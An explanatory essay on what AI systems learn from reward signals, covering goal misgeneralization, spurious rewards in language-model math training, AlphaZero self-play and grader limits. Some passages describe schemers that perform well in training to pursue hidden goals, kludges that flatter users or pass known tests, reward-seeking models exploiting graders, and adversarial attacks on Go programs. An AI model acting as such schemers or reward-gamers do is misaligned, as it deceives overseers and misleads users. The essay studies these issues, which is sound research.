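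In other systems, the result of training depends more on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. They trained models for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did about equally well on held-out data, but their performance varied on tests for particular weaknesses. Held-out data would also have failed to show which goal the CoinRun agent had, because both goals lead the agent to the same place on a new level with the coin at the end.

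D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favour the wrong solution. In one such case, an image classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse in training, because the marks carried information from the doctors' examinations. In CoinRun, an agent that fetches the coin loses no reward in training, so its designers can correct the goal without reducing performance.

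The same ambiguity can arise without any gradient steps. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Every example had two unknowns, and in each the model asked the user for both values before answering. Given "6 + 2", the model asked what 6 was. The prompt said to give the answer once all the values were known, but the examples also fitted a rule to ask at least one question first.

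### Different motives behind the same behaviour

The behavioural selection model of Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) applies similar reasoning to the motives an AI system might have. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes it as a way to work out which patterns of thinking lead to actions in training that help those patterns survive into deployment. Two such patterns are the fitness-seekers and schemers mentioned earlier. Fitness-seekers try to do well in training for its own sake, while schemers do so to serve some other goal. A third is a kludge, which pursues a collection of stand-ins that happened to work in training, such as passing known test cases or flattering the user. If one way of behaving is best in training, the best version of each will behave that way, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

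The post argues that the motives still matter because they lead to different behaviour after release. It also concedes that the model leaves out how a system's motives may change when the system reflects on them, which might be the most important influence.

The CoinRun agent is most like a kludge with a single stand-in. Its network had no memory and saw only one frame at a time, so it could hardly have worked out that it was in training. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. It would be misleading to say that this agent understood more than its training did, because the reward function depended on the coin and the critic's estimates barely did. The agent kept its unintended goal because pursuing it never lowered its reward in the training levels, which can happen with even a simple policy.

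The agent's simplicity also made it easier to correct. An agent that just runs right keeps doing so when the coin is moved, so it loses reward. A model that works out what its grader rewards could adapt to the new levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a model might score as well as the intended one no matter how much designers broadened the training data.

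## Language models that improve on random rewards

In CoinRun, three different goals earned the same reward, but all three earned more than standing still. When a coin toss decides the reward, every policy has an expected return of 0.5, so the reward doesn't favour any policy over another. If a model does better on a mathematics test after training on such a reward, its mathematical ability can't have come from the reward.

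Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Normally, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program scores each one 1 or 0, as in the coding run. Here the program does so by comparing the answer's final result with the known solution. The update rule, GRPO, then measures each score relative to the average for that problem's 16 answers. Shao and colleagues changed only what earned a 1, keeping the problems and settings the same. Their main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

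| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because many of them were close to the right ones. The gain from coin-toss rewards is harder to explain. It was nearly three quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards, and rewarding answers at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also improved the model, though at different speeds.

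The result mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models barely improved on random or wrong rewards, and some got worse, although correct rewards helped OLMo. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than its training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

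### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that distinguished Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the other models. Before the experiment, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output and wrote that out instead. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers in words alone. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

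Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much the habit matters. If each method kept its old accuracy, using code 95.6% of the time would give 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28, or about 59.5%. That is 10 points above the starting score, so it accounts for about half of the gain. (The estimate assumes that code would help as much on the problems the model used to answer in words, which may not be true.)

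A test that involved no training supports the explanation. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The sentence contains no mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability it was using. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Python doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. When answers with Python could no longer earn the reward, rewarding the required format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also brought out other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

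### How clipping could strengthen a habit

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When a fair coin decides the rewards, about as many correct answers get a negative score as a positive one, and the upward and downward updates cancel on average. So the improvement from random rewards can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, a safety feature of the update rule, upsets this balance. In their setup, the model writes 1,024 answers, and training then takes eight steps, each using 128 of them. By the later steps, the model differs slightly from the version that wrote the answers. Clipping stops an answer from pushing a token (a word or part of a word) any further once the token's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction of the push.

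Suppose a token had a probability of 0.02 when the model wrote the answer. If its probability has since risen above 0.024, positive scores no longer affect it but negative scores still push it down. If it has fallen below 0.016, only positive scores affect it. Clipping therefore tends to move the probability back toward 0.02.

For a token that started with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore never blocks upward pushes on that token, but it does block downward pushes if the token's probability falls below 0.68. On balance, common tokens get a small upward push, whether or not they lead to correct answers. A model that usually writes Python would therefore become more likely to write it.

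When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance. They first presented the mechanism as a conjecture. In a February 2026 revision, they present it as the explanation and add that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

The main challenge comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping affected at most 0.2% of this model's tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This difference in size doesn't settle the matter, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while a small correction that is always in the same direction can add up. Their experiments are stronger evidence, since several runs improved without clipping and some runs with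 clipping got worse.

Chen and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose 12 of a model's 16 answers are correct. Correct rewards, measured from the group average, would give those answers a total of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. With 8 correct answers, the total would be 8 × (1 − 8/16) = 4. They define the damage as how far a random reward falls short of this total, and the total is smaller for the stronger model. But by their formula the average damage is also 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so random rewards give the correct answers an average total of zero in both. This helps to explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why they improve.

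### Test problems in the pretraining data

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It could not do this for any problem in LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen.

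They then trained the model on arithmetic expressions generated by a program from random numbers, so that its pretraining data could not have contained them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall leaked problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a paper from January 2026, similarly attributes the effect to memorization shortcuts that training activates.

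The leak is well documented, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't fully separate memory from habit, because a habit of writing Python might help with a geometry problem but do little for a long fraction. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen's accuracy held up when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so the model was not just reciting answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, which suggests that the habit depended on having seen similar problems.

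The starting score is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained model scores much higher without the official chat template, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brings it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those from official releases and standardized tests, and found discrepancies. Shao and colleagues themselves noticed that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial score considerably. This makes it less surprising that meaningless rewards can also improve its performance.

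### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

Chen and colleagues had also seen gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. They take this as evidence that leaked problems are not the cause, but they also say the Llama model's base model and teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

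In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using newly generated arithmetic word problems and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. With random rewards, a version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% and gained only 4.3 points on average. The next version, which had been trained on 5 billion more tokens from a more carefully chosen mixture with more task-focused text, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average.

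The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight reached between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. A model that starts at 13.5% also has far more room to rise than to fall, so random changes can raise the average if they sometimes reach a much better policy.

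Mao and colleagues prove that the reward carries no information about correctness. If two graders with different lists of correct answers ignored their lists and based rewards on the same coin tosses, both training runs would be identical at every step, so nothing in either model could depend on which list was right. The proof covers only the training. Some of the paper's figures show the best of eight runs, chosen by test score, and that choice introduces as much as log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about correctness. The average gains don't depend on this selection.

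Two further experiments suggest where the improvement comes from. In one, Mao and colleagues trained the two neighbouring versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, whichever version had written the answers. In the other, they replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a model that started at 20.5% reached as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. An instruction with no problem attached can prompt the model to write the way it learned to write when doing arithmetic, though it can't teach the model arithmetic.

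*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the clipping, contamination and model-strength explanations and leaves the question open, because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. But in all three explanations, the model's mathematical ability comes from what it had learned before the random rewards began.

### Bits per episode

Even a correct reward carries little information. If a model writes a 1,000-token solution, and about 5 in 16 of its solutions pass, a pass-or-fail result conveys at most −(0.3125 log₂ 0.3125 + 0.6875 log₂ 0.6875), or about 0.90 bits. If half the solutions passed, it would convey up to 1 bit, the maximum for any pass rate. If one in a hundred passed, it would convey at most 0.08 bits on average, because a failure would be expected.

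Now suppose the model learns to predict a worked solution of the same length and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.25. Each token then carries −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, and the whole solution carries 2,000 bits, more than 2,000 times as much as the reward. Many of those bits concern wording rather than mathematics, so the useful difference is smaller. The blog post *bits per sample* points out that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward, so the gap can also be larger.

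The AI company Thinking Machines applied this argument to a real training run in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, as much information as 160 of the worked solutions in the example above. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million answers (10,400 × 32 × 16), so its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, about two thirds of a megabyte.

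*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses approximate sizes for GPT-4 and its training data to estimate that a large language model has roughly 3 bits of storage for each token of its pretraining text. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards carried no more information than a model could store from 1.8 million tokens of pretraining text. Language models are pretrained on trillions of tokens.

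### How many weights have to change

If the reward carries so little information, the model should need few adjustable numbers to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, and only these change in training. In the smallest version, the thin matrices held about 3 million numbers in total, for a model with 8 billion weights.

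Even this version learned as well from rewards as training that changed every weight. But small corrections fell behind in supervised training on large sets of written answers, as they ran out of capacity. The researchers chose a Llama model because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improved its mathematics, which would have made it harder to measure what the rewards added.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA, a method that can train a model by changing a single number. That number sets how far to move the weights in a fixed direction, which TinyLoRA builds from the original weights and random matrices. If the number is stored in 16 bits, training can only choose among 65,536 models, so any improvement must depend almost entirely on what was already in the frozen weights.

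Even when updates are small, the reward may have carried fewer bits than the correction could hold, and the model's behaviour may have changed a lot. A single number can switch a model from solving problems in words to solving them in code, but it can't store the rules of algebra for a model that has never learned them.

### New abilities or existing ones

These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use the ones they already have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right.

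Suppose a model is tested on two problems. Before training, it solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, so its average success rate with one attempt is 16%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its average is 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the untrained model almost always solves the first and solves the second with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, while the trained model still solves only the first.

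Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and kinds of task. The trained models did better than the untrained ones when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The untrained models could also already produce the kind of reasoning found in the trained models' answers. Training on a stronger model's written answers, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning. This fits the counting argument, since those answers supply a target at every token.

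However, some evidence suggests that training can take a model beyond its original abilities. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with generated arithmetic, correct rewards took Qwen past their estimate of the untrained model's ceiling. They suggested 16 attempts as a plausible measure of that ceiling, but the untrained model might have caught up if given more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond the base model's abilities if it follows a curriculum, usually a series of problems that get harder in stages.

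A curriculum could help a model learn to solve hard problems. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, and the model takes each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It will take both about once in a million attempts, so a run of 320,000 will probably never reward the solution. If easier problems need only the first step, about 320 of the 320,000 attempts will earn a reward for it. Once the model takes the first step routinely, it will solve the hard problem about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce the second step.

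Whether this is a new ability depends on what counts as already having it. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it could solve any problem whose solution can be written down. If the model would have needed a million attempts to find a solution before training, I would call the trained model's ability new, even though both steps were already there. If it already found the solution in 2% of attempts, it seems more accurate to say that training made it reliable.

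### Where the mathematics came from

Mao and colleagues' experiments with correct rewards show most clearly what pretraining contributes. An early version of OLMo-2, pretrained on 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on average from training with correct rewards. The version from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, gained 79.5 points from the same training. The two versions were rewarded by the same rule and differed in how much text they had been pretrained on.

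When a language model knows more mathematics than its reward signal could have taught it, it usually learned the mathematics from text. That text was part of its training, and people wrote much of it. The model's extra knowledge therefore doesn't show that it has surpassed its training as a whole or the people who designed it.

The number of bits in a model's reward limits what it can learn from that reward, but not what it can work out. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so in principle a model can find it with no further information, given enough computation and a good method. A system that plays against itself can work out much more, because it can generate its own problems and needs only the rules of the game to score them.

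## AlphaZero: exact rules as the judge of a superhuman player

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights and using no human games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times at one minute a move, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

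The only grader of AlphaZero's moves was the code that applies the rules of chess. This code can detect checkmate and determine the winner, but it contains nothing about which openings are sound or how much a bishop is worth. Like the three unit tests for the median function, it has no beliefs about what it grades. Besides the rules, the designers supplied only a few practical details, such as the grid layout of the board and a maximum length for games. AlphaZero learned to play far better chess than its designers, so it can't have got its skill by copying theirs.

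### Learning from a search

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, p, with an entry for each legal move. It also outputs a number, v, that estimates how the game will end, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

In training, the program ran 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a path of moves and replies from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network assigns it a value, which the program averages into its estimates for the moves that led there. The shares of simulations that began with each legal move form a new list of probabilities, π, from which the program randomly draws its actual move.

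Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search tries them 200, 80 and 520 times. Then π is 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, because the last move turned out much better than the network had estimated.

At the end of the game, the rules give the result, z. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, the sum pulls its move probabilities towards those from the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. In the example, the sum changes each move's logit in proportion to π − p, which is −0.35, −0.20 and +0.55 for the three moves. The neglected move becomes more likely even if the player who chose it went on to lose. An update rule that used only the result would have made every move the loser played less likely, whether it was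 good or bad.

This helps only if the search's probabilities are better than the network's, and a much smaller game shows why they usually are. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose a program searches just one move ahead, and its network at first values every pile at 0. The search then finds only that a player facing one, two or three stones can win at once by taking them all, because the rules score that as a win. Once the network has learned this, a search from four stones finds that every move leaves the opponent a winning pile, so the network learns that four is lost. Next, the search finds that five, six and seven are won, because a player can leave four, and then that eight is lost.

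Each search looks a little further ahead than the network can, and training stores the result in the network, so the next search starts from there. Eventually the program leaves a multiple of four whenever it can, although nobody programmed that strategy.

Chess is messier because the search relies on estimates that may be wrong. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions tends to cancel these errors, whereas traditional chess programs pass the largest error up to the move they are considering. Game results, which the rules decide, matter here too, because without them the network and the search could converge on values unrelated to winning.

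### Nine megabytes of results

A chess game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, so the results carried at most 69.7 million bits, or 8.7 megabytes. The three results were presumably not equally common, which would make the true total lower. For example, if 60% of the games were draws and the rest were split evenly between wins and losses, each result would carry about 1.37 bits, for a total of about 60 million bits.

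The network learned from the search's move probabilities as well as from game results, whereas the language models rewarded for correct answers learned from results alone. It trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, 65 for every game played. Each position came with the search's probability for every move. The gap between the search's probabilities (π) and the network's (p) is Σ π log₂(π/p), the average number of extra bits needed to record moves drawn from π in a code designed for p. For the three moves above, it is −0.32 − 0.16 + 1.76, or 1.28 bits. One position could therefore correct the network by nearly as many bits as the result of a whole game, although the gap shrinks as the network improves.

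None of these bits came from outside the run. Anyone with the program, the starting weights and the random numbers it used could in principle repeat the training and reproduce every game and search. AlphaZero's search applied the grader's own rules in every simulation, whereas in the mathematics experiments the grader had an answer key that the model couldn't see.

### Information for a learner with limited time

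Claude Shannon's theory measures information by how uncertain an outcome is, and a deterministic calculation can't increase that uncertainty, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) for any function f. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, leads to much the same conclusion. AlphaZero's weights are the output of a fairly short program and some random numbers, so by this measure they contain no more information than the program and those numbers.

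*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses something important, since the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the values of pieces. The paper traces the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing time. Such an observer could work out the outcome of every chess position under perfect play from the rules alone. Anyone else has to do some computing to learn about the game, and generating AlphaZero's chess games took 5,000 specialised processors nine hours.

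Their alternative, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), is defined for a learner with a time limit T. Among programs that run within the limit, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity, which is the structure this learner can extract from the data. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner. One way Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity is to add up gaps between a teacher's predictions and a student's over a training run. The 1.28 bits above measure a gap of this kind, with the search as teacher.

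Computation can increase both quantities. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, but to an observer with limited time and without the seed, it looks like almost a million random bits and contains almost nothing to learn.

Finzi and colleagues also tested elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and its two neighbours' states. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

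Rule 15 turns each cell into the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. If the ends of the row are joined, 48 steps shift the row by 48 places, and the models learned this quickly. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated to write down, but the models made no progress on it. Rule 54 produces patterns that are complex but partly predictable, and the models kept improving with more training. They extracted far more structure from Rule 54's data than from the other two, although the three programs were about the same length and ran for the same number of steps. Computation therefore creates usable information only if its results contain patterns that a limited learner can find.

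The order of the data can also affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Both orders contain the same total information by Shannon's measure. Working out the moves from the final position was harder, but models with enough computation learned more structure from that order.

These experiments go well beyond what Finzi and colleagues can prove. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues show that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow growth. Epiplexity also counts all learnable structure, including structure that doesn't help with the task at hand. In AlphaZero's case, the game results tied what the network learned to winning.

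AlphaZero could therefore gain knowledge that was not available in usable form from its designers or the rules, even though no new information in Shannon's sense entered the system. It gained this knowledge through training, because the search that worked it out was part of the training run. The network always learned from a search that looked further ahead than the network could alone. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, and learning from these stronger searches let it surpass the earlier ones.

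### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to world champions

Some of what AlphaZero learned was already known to people. It discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings for itself and played them often in training. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read from the trained network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Other strong chess programs may rely on ideas that fit human terms less well. For a different network of grandmaster strength, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

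Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that people lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer computes for each position. For a given starting position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. Their method favoured directions that used few activations, and nobody had to specify the concept in advance.

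To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. Most of the directions they found did not represent concepts worth teaching, so they tested each one on a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Selecting concepts this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

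A student trained on positions that illustrate a concept improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Passing on the ideas took very little computation compared with finding them. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the first student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

Schut and colleagues then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns in human games explained them about as well as, or better than, patterns in AlphaZero's games. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The comparison with human games is a reasonable test of whether an idea is unusual in human play, but it can't show that no person had ever thought of it.

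In the human test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
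| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but if each concept is treated as one observation, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, and possibly much less, so the evidence is weaker than their standard error suggests.

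One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

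Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, but Schut and colleagues used one only for the machine students, not for the champions. Still, players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely, so encouragement probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

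### Gaps that self-play did not expose

A program can teach world champions something and still make mistakes that a person can exploit. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly from self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

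The rules of Go would have scored these losses correctly whenever they occurred, so the problem was in the data, as in CoinRun. Positions that almost never come up in self-play barely affect a player's reward. If a type of position arises in one self-play game in ten million, AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go would have included it about twice, but an opponent who knows the weakness can aim for it in every game.

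Search helps less when the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but most of the simulations will repeat a shared error. Only a search deep enough to reach the consequences would reveal it.

Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, with the rules penalising their blunders. Exact scoring ensures that the results of a player's games are right, but those games may not cover everything an opponent might do, and the player may not learn the right general lesson from its losses.

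### Proof checkers

Exact rules can judge a mathematical proof, much as they judge a game of chess. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. The check doesn't depend on why a theorem is interesting or how convincing a step sounds. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes companies' interest in mathematics to the prospect of combining machine learning's insights with this kind of precision.

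Proofs are harder to learn from than games in one respect. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the games stay close enough for their results to be informative. The difficulty of an open problem is fixed, and a model learns almost nothing from a checker that rejects every attempt. Easier problems can help, as in the curriculum example, but a person or a program has to supply them.

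A checker also checks only the statement it is given. Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give 0, so the checker will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. Someone who forgets this convention can write a formal statement that differs from the theorem they intended, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it. The three unit tests have the same limitation, which is why the middle-item function passes them. Chess has no such gap, because the designers wanted a program that wins under the rules.

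A mathematician who referees a paper may notice things the checker can't, such as that the formal statement isn't the intended one, that the theorem is trivial, or that a gap in the proof is easy to mend. But she may also miss an error in a fluent argument, which the checker would catch. This difference matters most when a model becomes better than its grader at the task. A chess player can't get a lost position scored as a win, however strong it becomes, but a model that writes more persuasive proofs may also get more of its wrong ones past a referee.

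OpenAI's recent mathematical work has used both kinds of grader. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have AI models attempt ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review. For a set of ten results in August, the company added formal proofs. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the model but says that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the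 one in the manuscript.

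## Language models graded by people and by weaker models

A mathematician who checks whether a formal statement matches the one in a manuscript may wrongly conclude that it does. Because she has beliefs, a model she grades can literally know more than she does. The same may be true when the grader is another language model.

It is less obvious what would make one party better informed than the other. A programmer who reviews a model's code may know less than the model about sorting but more about what the customer wants. We also can't require the better-informed party to be closer to the truth on every question, because nobody would meet that standard. For example, someone who learns that a function has passed its tests should become more confident that it works. If it is the middle-item function, learning this true fact will have made their belief less accurate.

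### Better informed from someone's standpoint

Christiano's solution in *Towards formalizing universality* is to ask whom a third party would trust. Let E₁ and E₂ be two sets of beliefs, each a table that lists the value its holder expects, on average, for every quantity. Let E be the beliefs of an observer who compares them. From that observer's standpoint, E₁ epistemically dominates E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

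for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ.

A bounded quantity is one that can't grow without limit. X might be 1 if a function is correct and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is the probability that the function is correct. Φ is a piece of information about the two tables, such as "E₁'s estimate of X is about 0.1 and E₂'s is about 0.8", and the vertical bar means "given that". Christiano wants Φ to be simple to define and, roughly speaking, to depend on only finitely many entries, each known to finite precision. The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what she then expects E₁'s estimate of X to be. If the two sides are always equal, the observer defers to E₁ no matter what else she learns about either party.

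Suppose a model and a programmer each estimate the probability that a function is correct, and an observer expects 160 such functions to turn out as follows.

| Model's estimate | Programmer's estimate | Functions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 70 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 70 | 7 |

The programmer is a good forecaster, since 64 of the 80 functions she puts at 0.8 are correct, which is exactly 80%. But of the functions she puts at 0.8 and the model puts at 0.1, only 1 in 10 is correct, so an observer who sees both estimates should adopt the model's. The observer never has reason to replace the model's estimate with the programmer's. On this question the model dominates the programmer, even though her estimate was closer for the one function in the second row that works.

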